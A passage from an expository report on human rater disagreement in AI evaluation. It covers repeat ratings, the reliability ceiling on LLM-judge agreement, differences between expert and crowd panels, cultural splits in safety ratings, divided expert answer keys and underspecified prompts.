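Differences in skill between raters can't explain the result without hard items either. If raters of varying skill are assigned to items at random, the number of yes answers on an item has the same distribution as if every rater had average skill, which is the two-type model that had already failed to fit. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman reached the same conclusion by arguing that skill differences would turn the counts into two bell curves, which also fitted badly. Their argument is shaky because it applies a theorem about averages over many items to the counts for single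 items.

The counts do not show that individual people were guessing. Ten raters who each flip a fair coin produce the same distribution of votes as ten raters drawn from a population in which half would always say yes and half always no. Several of the hard pairs suggest real differences of interpretation. In one, a man sobs as he is charged with killing his son, and raters had to judge whether this implies that he killed him. Experts had answered yes, under guidelines that accepted very probable inferences. The online workers' shorter instructions didn't mention probable inferences and required the first text to imply every part of the second, so a worker who answered no may have been following the instructions.

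### Asking the same people again

Asking raters to judge the same item twice can separate guessing from settled opinion. If a rater has a fixed answer to a yes/no question but gives the other answer by mistake 10 percent of the time, the two ratings will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. If the rater guesses by flipping a fair coin, they will match only half the time. Two different raters also match half the time on an evenly divided item, so a higher rate of agreement with themselves than with each other suggests that raters have settled opinions.

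In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of language model responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was weak, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that large slips were rare and that much of the disagreement was stable. However, agreement within one point is a loose standard, because two raters who differ by a point on most items can also have a low alpha.

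Experts were less consistent in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), where they marked errors in AI-written narration for videos and later rechecked 90 of the descriptions. For Italian, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for awkward English wording but 0.26 for wrong actions and 0.19 for missing names. Of the descriptions they first flagged for a missing name, the experts flagged only a third on the second pass. Whether a name is missing seems closer to a matter of fact than whether wording is awkward, so a question with a definite answer doesn't guarantee consistent ratings. People searching for faults miss some, and they can miss different ones on different days.

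A rater who gives the same rating every time can still be wrong. Someone who doesn't know the rule for century years will approve the reply that 2100 is a leap year each time they see it, and only their reason, "2100 is divisible by four", shows the mistake.

### Asking raters to check their reasons

*VariErr NLI* uses raters' explanations of their labels to check for errors. Four raters labeled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference, and could give a pair more than one label as long as they explained each. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The study counts a label on a pair as an error only if none of the raters who chose it endorsed their own explanation.

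In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they could cost as much as $5. A rater marked this as a contradiction because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that explanation because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. Two of the other three raters accepted the explanation, so a majority vote among them would have kept a label that the first rater had abandoned.

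Before the check, the 500 pairs had 878 different labels between them. The check removed 129, or 15 percent, and raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so mistakes explained some of the variation, but much of it remained. A stricter version kept an explanation only if at least two of the three other raters accepted it. This raised alpha to 0.69 but would discard sound explanations that most of the other raters didn't understand.

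Self-review can overcount mistakes, because raters judged their old reasons alongside everyone else's and some may have given way to a persuasive colleague without having been wrong. It can also miss mistakes, because a rater with a firm misconception will endorse it again. The method is best at catching mistakes that people can recognize once they slow down.

### Separating item, rater and residual variance

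With repeat ratings, an evaluator can use Chew and colleagues' model to estimate how much of the error comes from confusing items, how much comes from error-prone raters and how much is residual variance, which includes slips and reactions specific to one person and one item. The researchers recommend clearer guidelines for confusing items, screening and calibration for raters, and shorter sessions or breaks for lapses of attention.

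They tried their framework on the VariErr data with two definitions of error. The first counted a label as an error if it differed from the label whose explanations had received the most approval. The estimated standard deviation, on the log-odds scale, was 0.74 between items and 0.30 between raters. The second counted a label as an error if its own author later rejected the explanation for it. The standard deviation between items then fell to 0.05, while the one between raters rose to 1.19. Departures from the consensus therefore depended more on the sentence pair than on the rater, but later rejections depended almost entirely on the rater.

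Chew and colleagues take these and related results as evidence that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single shared truth. The data support this only weakly, because four raters are too few to estimate reliably how much raters in general differ, and one person who readily rejects earlier work could account for much of the 1.19. The study also reports a spread of 0.22 between "trials", but these were two ways of scoring the same rating, so the figure does not measure how often people change their answers. The framework is sound, and a panel of twenty raters who each rated the same items more than once would test it much better.

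### Expert review and a faulty answer key

When raters' reasons conflict, an evaluator can ask an expert to adjudicate. This works well for the leap-year reply, where the expert only has to look up a rule. On harder questions the expert may be the one who is wrong, and an evaluator who asks only one expert won't see a split that could reveal the mistake.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and the team turned every answer into numbers that would be hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions to these problems. The corrected solutions all matched the model's answers, which brought its score to 49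 out of 50.

No panel voted on these answers, but the case shows that a strong model's disagreement with the answer key can now be a reason to recheck an expert's label, much as a dissenting rater's would be. The corrections were well supported, because two independent calculations are unlikely to reach the same unusual number by accident. Accidental matches are common with yes/no labels, so some errors in the key will happen to favor the model. An evaluator who rechecks only the items the model got "wrong" will leave those errors in place and raise its score unfairly. Also checking a random sample of the items where the model and the key agree gives an estimate of how many such errors there are.

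Chandra and colleagues also found two prompts that did not fully specify a convention, and accepted the agents' different choices. Those prompts needed more than one acceptable answer, but an adjudicator who can only declare a winner would have handled them the same way as the faulty solutions, which needed correcting.

### When a minority should overrule a majority

If an evaluator knows how accurate the raters are and their mistakes are independent, the evaluator can calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. On a yes/no question, a vote from a rater who is right with probability *a* multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by *a* / (1 − *a*). Suppose a specialist who is right 95 percent of the time disagrees with three raters who are each right 65 percent of the time. The specialist's vote multiplies the odds for one answer by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the other three votes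 together multiply the odds for the other answer by (0.65 / 0.35)³ ≈ 6.4. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the specialist has about a 75 percent chance of being right. Five raters with 65 percent accuracy would be needed to outweigh the specialist, and more if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Evaluators rarely know accuracy this well, especially on unusual items. A reason that others can check is a better ground for overruling a majority. The three dissenters on the leap-year reply can cite the calendar rule, and most of the other seven would probably change their ratings on seeing it. The case for overruling a majority is strongest when raters are looking for faults. If one rater points to a false sentence in a long reply, the nine who approved the reply may have missed it, just as the experts on video narration missed faults they had flagged before. The evaluator should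 still confirm the fault, because some raters flag too much.

Low support alone is a poor reason to call a rating wrong. *VariErr NLI* ranked its labels by how few people in an earlier panel of 100 raters per pair had chosen them, and only 35 of the top 100 were errors by the study's definition. Ranking labels by how many of the three other raters' judgments supported their explanations put 47 errors in the top 100. GPT-4, a model long since surpassed, found 46 when it read the explanations.

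Once a check has settled the answer, the evaluator should correct the gold label and keep the item. For the leap-year reply, the new label is "wrong", and an LLM judge that assigns that label should get full credit. Using the original seven-to-three split as the target would reward a judge for assigning 70 percent probability to the incorrect label.

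## Panels that agree among themselves and not with each other

Looking up the calendar rule settles whether the leap-year reply is correct. Ratings of quality, helpfulness or harm usually have no such rule, so evaluators tend to trust a label when the raters agree on it. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If three people all give a summary a 2, three more people like them would probably also give it a 2, but three people with different training, or from a different country, might agree just as closely on a 4.

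### The ceiling on agreement with a panel

Evaluators often test an LLM judge by correlating its scores with a panel's mean ratings. Even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1, because the mean of a few ratings depends partly on chance.

Call an item's mean rating *Y*. It equals *T*, the average that a very large panel of the same kind of people would give, plus *E*, the error from having asked only a few of them. If *T* and *E* are unrelated, the reliability of the mean ratings is

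R = Var(*T*) / Var(*Y*)

This is the share of the variance between items that reflects *T* rather than the choice of raters. Now let *S* be an outside score, such as an LLM judge's. The judge has no information about which few people the evaluator happened to ask, so *S* is unrelated to *E* and can match *Y* only by matching *T*. It follows that

corr(*S*, *Y*) = corr(*S*, *T*) × √R

No correlation exceeds 1, so the judge's correlation with the panel can be at most √R. (A judge trained on these same ratings could exceed the limit by memorizing the errors.)

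Larger panels have a higher ceiling. If individual raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula, which *PainterBench* used to set its panel size, gives the following values.

| Raters | Reliability R | Ceiling √R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The formula needs the same number of raters for every item. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling without that condition. The method divides the variance of each item's ratings by that item's number of raters, averages the results over all items, and subtracts that average from the variance of the item means. The result is an estimate of Var(*T*). Cumlin checked the method by randomly splitting the raters of four datasets in half. The squared ceiling should equal the correlation between the two halves' mean ratings. Both were 0.80 for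 one speech dataset, and in the worst case the squared ceiling was 0.26 and the correlation was 0.30.

Both halves came from the same pool, though, and Cumlin's check assumes that the two groups have similar biases. *T* is what people of this kind would say on average, and the derivation doesn't show that this is the right answer. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) notes that a score close to such a ceiling probably has little room for true improvement. That holds for predicting the panel, but a judge at the ceiling may just have learned the panel's biases.

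### One judge and two panels

An LLM judge's correlation with human ratings can depend almost entirely on which humans did the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a public collection of summaries that 16 systems each wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and SummEval published the two panels' ratings separately. Narayanan had one LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, score every summary and compared its scores with each panel's mean ratings.

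| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge's correlation with crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts' correlation with crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Reliability of experts' mean | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Reliability of crowdworkers' mean | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

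An evaluator with only the crowd ratings would conclude that the judge was useless, because its correlation with them was 0.03 against a ceiling of about 0.91, while one with only the expert ratings would call the same judge fairly good. The experts themselves predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the gap. Across six versions of Qwen2.5, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

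Random error doesn't explain the disagreement between the panels either. If both panels had the same *T*, their mean coherence ratings would correlate at about √(0.79 × 0.83) = 0.81. They correlate at 0.04, so the panels are consistently rating different things.

Narayanan then tested whether each panel's ratings could be used to compare summarization systems, which is SummEval's purpose. The test measures how much of the total variance in ratings lies between the average ratings of the 16 systems. This share was 18 to 34 percent for the experts, depending on which quality was rated, and about 1 percent for the crowdworkers, which is what randomly shuffled ratings would produce. Ranking the systems by the crowdworkers' ratings would therefore be close to arbitrary, even though those ratings are reliable.

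It is less clear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Narayanan points to the source article, because differences between articles account for 11 to 16 percent of the variance in their ratings, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance, but this leaves most of the variance unexplained. For coherence, the systems and articles together account for about 13 percent of the variance and random error for about 17 percent. The other 70 percent reflects something about individual summaries that the crowdworkers agreed on but neither the experts nor the judge picked up.

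The crowd's ratings may be attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, which would produce this whole pattern. Narayanan checked the data by counting rows and reproducing published values of Krippendorff's alpha, but neither check would detect such a mix-up, because alpha doesn't depend on which summary a set of ratings belongs to. There is no direct evidence of an error. Having new crowdworkers rate a few dozen of the summaries would settle the question.

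Narayanan does not claim to know the cause, or that the experts are right. The panels differed in procedure as well as membership. The crowdworkers rated once, while the experts rated again after seeing one another's first scores. SummEval reports an alpha of 0.41 for the experts' first round, 0.71 for their second, and 0.49 for the crowd. An evaluator choosing the panel with higher agreement after the first round would have picked the crowd. The experts' later gain may reflect corrected mistakes, deference to colleagues, or both.

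The study also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. However, the divergence has a precedent in 2021 work on machine translation by Freitag and colleagues, which Narayanan cites. In that work, professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the systems substantially differently.

### Raters from different backgrounds

Safety ratings show a similar gap between specialists and other people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 350 chatbot conversations, each judged by the same 104 American raters of varied age and ethnicity. That count excludes 19 raters removed for careless work. A trust and safety expert also labeled every conversation. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of them. On 30 percent, only the expert's label was "unsafe", and on 4 percent, only the crowd's was. Random error is small in a panel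 of 104, so it can explain few of these differences. The experts also write the guidelines for such evaluations, which may explain why they apply a stricter standard.

Culture can divide raters who have the same role. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, used an international survey to group raters by country into four broad sets of values. One item was an angry comment asking how many decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from countries with more traditional values marked it as harmful, and none of the eight from countries with more secular values did. Each group was unanimous, but an evaluator who didn't know the raters' countries would see only an eight-to-five split.

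The researchers call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one of the four groups judges it probably unsafe. About 10 percent of items met this definition in most of the datasets they examined. I would treat that figure as an upper estimate because the definition allows groups as small as three raters, and small groups differ by chance. If two groups of three came from the same evenly divided population, the item would still count as culturally sensitive 22 percent of the time. With a stricter threshold, the researchers' 10 percent figure falls to about 3 percent.

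Background also predicts any one person's ratings poorly. Cultural region explained on average only about 5 percent of the stable differences between raters, and age, gender and ethnicity together explained about as much. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm. The probability that a Black rater would score an image higher than a White rater was only 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Small average differences can still change the labels on particular items. In simulations, five-person panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged for bias between 24 and 28 images that panels of everyone else passed.

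People outside a group sometimes see more harm in content about it than its members do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic.

The choice of panel can also change which chatbot ranks first. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have differed in the kinds of conversation they rated as well as in what they wanted. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits panels, so they have an interest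 in finding that panels matter.

### How pooling creates two peaks

When an evaluator pools ratings from two panels with different standards, the combined ratings can have two peaks even if each panel's ratings have only one. This could happen if ten people in Chicago and ten in Tokyo rated the tipping reply.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicago | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
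| Pooled | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measure this by starting at the tallest bar of the histogram, moving outward, and finding the largest rise from one bar to the next. They divide that rise by the height of the tallest bar to get a score from 0 to 1. Here each city scores 0, because its bars only get shorter away from the peak. In the pooled histogram, the bars rise from 3 to 7 at the far end, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. In their simulation of a misogynistic comment, the pooled score was 0.62, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men.

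If the two panels' typical ratings are close together, pooling them produces one broad peak instead of two. Either way, the gold label depends on how many raters were recruited for each panel. With twelve raters from Chicago and eight from Tokyo, the median rating is 4, and with the numbers reversed it is 2.

When a split item has few raters, some trait will separate the peaks by luck, so sorting the raters by age, gender and other traits in turn is not a reliable way to find the hidden panels. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a comment about autism. Two raters aged 18 to 24 gave it the top score for offensiveness, while most of those aged 45 and over gave it the lowest. However, one rater in their fifties also gave it the top score, and two young raters are very little evidence about their whole age group.

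A better test compares the real grouping with many random groupings of the same sizes, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos do. They estimate that about 20 raters per item are enough. They also warn against combining ratings across items before comparing groups. If women rate one comment high and another low, and men do the reverse, each group's combined ratings have two peaks and the difference between the groups disappears.

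In two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments' ratings stayed polarized however the raters were divided. One proposed explanation is that the panels were too small to include the relevant groups. The polarization score itself is probably also a cause, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 from three people produce the maximum score of 1.

### When the experts themselves are split

Recruiting only experts doesn't remove the problem. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a medical benchmark can make an expert and a random guesser look alike when its answer key comes from a divided panel. If a share *p* of experts supports the majority label on each item, another expert with the same training will match it with probability *p*, so that expert's expected accuracy is also *p*. On yes/no questions, a coin flip scores 50 percent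 on average, and an expert scores only ten points more when *p* is 0.6. That expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 of 100 labels, compared with a 99 percent chance when *p* is 0.9.

They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had set the answer key by majority vote, and three others had read the same images. Averaged over the findings in the dataset, the three were 95 percent accurate where the five had been unanimous and 63 percent accurate where the five had split three to two, close to what the model predicts. The table shows the results for one finding, whether the X-ray shows a support device such as a tube or pacemaker.

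| Vote behind the label | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 Preview's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model trailed the radiologists by 26 points on the unanimous X-rays and by only 5 on the most divided ones. A benchmark made up mostly of divided X-rays would have hidden most of its weakness. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy and the number of items separately for each level of agreement. Their most dramatic example, enlarged hearts, is weaker evidence because only about six of the 162 unanimous images were positive. The gap between radiologists and the model grew from 2 points overall to 35 on the unanimous images when measured by F1, a score that depends on how well a reader finds the positive cases. In plain accuracy, the gap on those images was 7 points.

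The argument is sound for answer keys made by majority vote, but it doesn't show that the divided X-rays have no right answer. A later scan or operation might show whether a patient had the condition, and a good radiologist scored against that evidence could do much better than 63 percent. Likewise, the 95 percent on unanimous images measures how well radiologists agree with other radiologists rather than how often they are right. *Position* (2026) adds that people may regard labels from elite hospitals as the best, although those labels also depend on the expertise available there at the time.

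### What to report about the panel

An evaluator who reports that an LLM judge "agrees with humans" should describe those humans: how they were recruited, where they live, what relevant training they have, what instructions they received, and whether they saw one another's ratings. If there was more than one panel, the evaluator should report each panel's results separately, along with the correlation between panels. For a benchmark that ranks systems, the evaluator should also report whether each panel's ratings separate the systems better than shuffled ratings would.

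The personal traits worth recording depend on the task. In *PluriHarms* (2026), education, gender and political affiliation predicted how harmful people found AI-related prompts, while ethnicity and income did not. Ethnicity did matter, however, in the ratings of AI-generated images. It makes sense to choose the traits before seeing which items split, based on who will use the system and who it could harm.

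Few datasets allow these checks. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported raters' demographics and country, and found eight. Narayanan examined 13 resources, and only SummEval had everything needed to compare two panels item by item. ChaosNLI reports how many people chose each label but not who chose what, so nobody can sort its hundred raters into groups. Up to five ratings were collected per item for HelpSteer2, but the dataset includes only the three that agreed most, which makes its panels look more reliable than they were.

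The simplest remedy is to publish every rating with an anonymous rater number and the name of the panel. Detailed personal data can identify raters, so a dataset may have to use broad categories such as "nurse, Kenya" instead of full profiles.

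## Answers that depend on unstated conditions

The Chicago and Tokyo panels rated the tipping reply differently because they had different countries in mind. A panel from a single city can split the same way if some of its members think of a trip abroad. Better training or stricter screening of raters would not prevent this, because the item doesn't specify the country.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and values

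*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) discusses a task in which raters decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers football fan and answer no. A Dutch rater might know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The item is ambiguous, meaning it gives too little information to settle which interpretation is meant. Each answer is correct under a reasonable interpretation, so both belong to the item's valid response set, which a later section uses for scoring. If the item said where William lives and who is speaking, the two raters could probably agree.

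An item is vague when raters all interpret it the same way but the instructions don't specify where to draw the line. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check an essay, the chatbot replies, "You clearly didn't proofread this," and raters mark the reply as rude or not rude. They all take it as blunt criticism of a careless essay, but some count bluntness as rude and others reserve the word for insults. The raters need a rule, such as "criticism of the user's effort counts as rude", and more facts about the user wouldn't help much.

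A precise rule can still be a bad one. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues imagine asking raters to label a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. The raters would agree almost perfectly, no matter how poor the list was.

Raters' explanations sometimes show that an item is vague. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural language inference item in which the first sentence is about an author's hunches on what can go wrong in agency management, and the second claims that the hunches were unrealistic. One rater chose "neutral" because the text did not say whether the hunches were realistic. Another also noted that the text did not call them unrealistic, but chose "contradiction". Both noticed the same gap but disagreed about which label it called for, although the second rater may have misunderstood the labels.

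Such differences can reflect lasting habits. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a rater's general readiness to apply several labels from their tendency to merge or separate particular neighboring emotions, and finds that these differences recur across items.

Raters can also agree on what an item means and still want different things from a reply. In one MultiPref pair that Zhang and colleagues examined, a user asks what concepts to put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One reply refuses, and the other engages with the question and calls it fascinating. A rater who puts caution first will prefer the refusal, while one who sees the game as ordinary creative work will prefer the other reply. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), writing about LLM judges, call this principled disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*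 (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, reports the same kind of disagreement among experts and attributes it to their differing professional frameworks.

A rule such as "Always prefer the refusal when a request involves political violence" would also make these raters agree almost unanimously, but some would be applying it against their own judgment. The evaluator would have chosen one side's values without resolving the disagreement.

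### How one item can have all three

The video game prompt also has the other two problems. The better reply may depend on an unstated condition, whether the user is really designing a game, and some raters may doubt that. The instruction to pick the better reply doesn't specify how much a small risk should count against a helpful answer. A three-to-one vote on this pair could come from any mixture of doubts about the user, different thresholds for risk and different values.

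The causes of disagreement are hard to separate even in principle. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that clarifying a safety policy often means making a choice about values. Their example is a requirement that a model's outputs encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The wording is unclear, but any clearer version would favor some people's understanding of those ideals over others'.

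Oesterling and colleagues looked for the causes of splits in the DICES safety ratings. For each rater, they fitted a simple set of rules that predicted an "unsafe" label from features of the conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject, and compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were asked to judge the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers call these cases policy ambiguity, but in this report's terms they are vagueness, because the raters understood the replies and the policy did not specify whether such replies were good enough.

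In another conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responded kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in values between age groups, but the chatbot changed the subject here just as it did in the vague cases. The raters' labels could therefore reflect either different values or different interpretations of an unclear instruction.

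A similar doubt applies to *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), which reports ratings of 9,738 chatbot replies to Arabic prompts. Three native speakers scored each reply from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained every score. On the most contested replies, some raters gave a 1 and others a 5, with coherent reasons on both sides. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that this disagreement is irreducible. However, the three raters usually came from different Arab regions and were asked to judge replies by widely recognized community norms. If a prompt doesn't name a country, raters may have different communities in mind, and naming a country might remove some of the disagreement.

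The scale in that study can also hide two-peaked ratings. A score of 3 meant "neutral or context-dependent", so a rater who noticed a missing fact gave the same score as one who found the reply mediocre. If every rater noticed that a tipping question lacked a needed fact, they would all give a 3, and the item would look as if they agreed the reply was mediocre.

### Splitting the variance by condition

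An evaluator who knows what each rater assumed can calculate how much of the variance is associated with the missing fact. Let *Y* be a rating and *C* the condition that the rater silently assumed. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *C*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *C*])

The first term is the average variance within each group of raters who assumed the same condition, weighted by group size. The second is the variance between the groups' mean ratings, with the same weights. The formula works because a rating's difference from the overall mean equals its difference from its group's mean plus the group mean's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the differences from each group's mean sum to zero.

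With two conditions, the second term simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)², where *p* is the share of raters who assumed the first condition and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two mean ratings. On the tipping reply, 60 percent of raters assumed the United States and their mean rating was 5, while 40 percent assumed Japan and their mean rating was 1. The variance between conditions is 0.6 × 0.4 × 4² = 3.84. Raters who assumed the same country gave identical ratings, so the variance within conditions is 0 and the missing country accounts for all of the variance.

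Now suppose that two of the six raters who imagine the United States find the reply too short and give it a 2, and that one of the four who imagine Japan gives it a 3 because the reply would be right in some other countries.

| | Ratings, United States assumed | Ratings, Japan assumed | Variance within conditions | Variance between conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
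| Variant | 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

In the variant, the group means are 4 and 1.5, so the variance between conditions is 0.24 × 2.5² = 1.5. The variance is 2 among raters who assumed the United States and 0.75 among those who assumed Japan, for a weighted average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.5. The total variance is 3, and the missing country now accounts for half of it. If the question named the United States and all ten raters responded like the six who had assumed it, the variance would fall only to 2, because they would still disagree about the reply's length.

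The formula also works for yes/no items. Suppose ten Americans and ten Dutch people rate the Cheesehead sentence, and one American and nine Dutch raters call it derogatory. The overall vote is ten to ten, with a variance of 0.25, just as if everyone had flipped a coin. Within each group, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other 0.16, or 64 percent of the total, comes from the difference between the groups.

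With small panels, chance alone produces some variance between conditions. If an evaluator sorts *n* ratings at random into *k* groups, the share of variance between the groups averages (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With ten raters, that is 11 percent for two groups and 44 percent for five. If every rater names a different country, all of the variance is between conditions, whatever the real cause of the split.

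Even in a large panel, variance between conditions may have causes other than the condition. If the raters who think of Japan are also stricter in general, their strictness adds to the difference between the group means. It is also hard to find out what raters assumed. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision, so a rater asked afterwards may name a country they thought of only when asked.

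### What a majority vote counts

On the tipping reply, the sizes of the two peaks reflect how many raters imagined each country. If two of the raters who imagined the United States had imagined Japan instead, the majority label would have changed from 5 to 1, by six votes to four, without anyone changing their mind about tipping in either country.

Adding raters makes the label more stable without making it more correct. If 60 percent of potential raters think of the United States first, a panel of 11 will produce a majority for 5 about 75 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so about 98 percent of the time. The larger panel more reliably shows which country most raters think of first, but its label would still be wrong for most of the chatbot's users if they mostly lived in Japan.

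"15 to 20 percent" and "don't tip" are each good advice in one country and bad advice in the other. An evaluator who compares only these two replies will see a six-to-four vote for the first and may wrongly conclude that it is slightly better. The evaluator will also miss the best reply, which would ask which country the user is in or briefly cover both. That reply might get a 5 from all ten raters.

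A vote also ignores how much each group gains or loses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for any information that affects people's ratings but is not an input to the model trained on them. Its example is a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income customers rate its replies. Most prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot provide less of that information. Poorer students may be unable to afford college without it.

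To put numbers on this, suppose 80 percent of customers have high incomes, and measure the benefit of each reply from 0 to 10.

| | High-income (80%) | Low-income (20%) | Average benefit | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with grant information | 8 | 10 | 8.4 | 20% |
| Reply without it | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 80% |

The reply without grant information wins by a wide margin, although the other has the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley–Terry method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting theory term that here means the average probability that a reply beats another one. With two replies, this is the same as ranking them by share of votes. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen replies, but more votes would not correct the ranking in this example.

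### How often missing information splits a panel

The best direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging pairs, which made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. MultiPref's raters compared the replies directly and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, so the researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

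The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. The table shows how often each cause occurred among the diverging pairs.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
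| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160 percent in each dataset because one pair can have several causes. The first row is closest to ambiguity in this section's sense. In one example, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply, the chatbot describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. Each reply suits a different reading of the request.

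Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate that underspecified prompts contribute to a split in about 8 percent of all pairs in MultiPref (0.39 × 0.20) and 5 percent in HelpSteer2 (0.24 × 0.22).

The true share could be higher, because some of the other causes also involve missing facts. Zhang and colleagues say raters disagree over complexity when replies suit users with different backgrounds and goals, and a user's background is an unstated condition. Adding those pairs would raise the estimates to at most 12 and 8 percent. Their example of a disagreement over length is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The question doesn't specify who the gift is for, so a longer reply may be better because it covers more possibilities.

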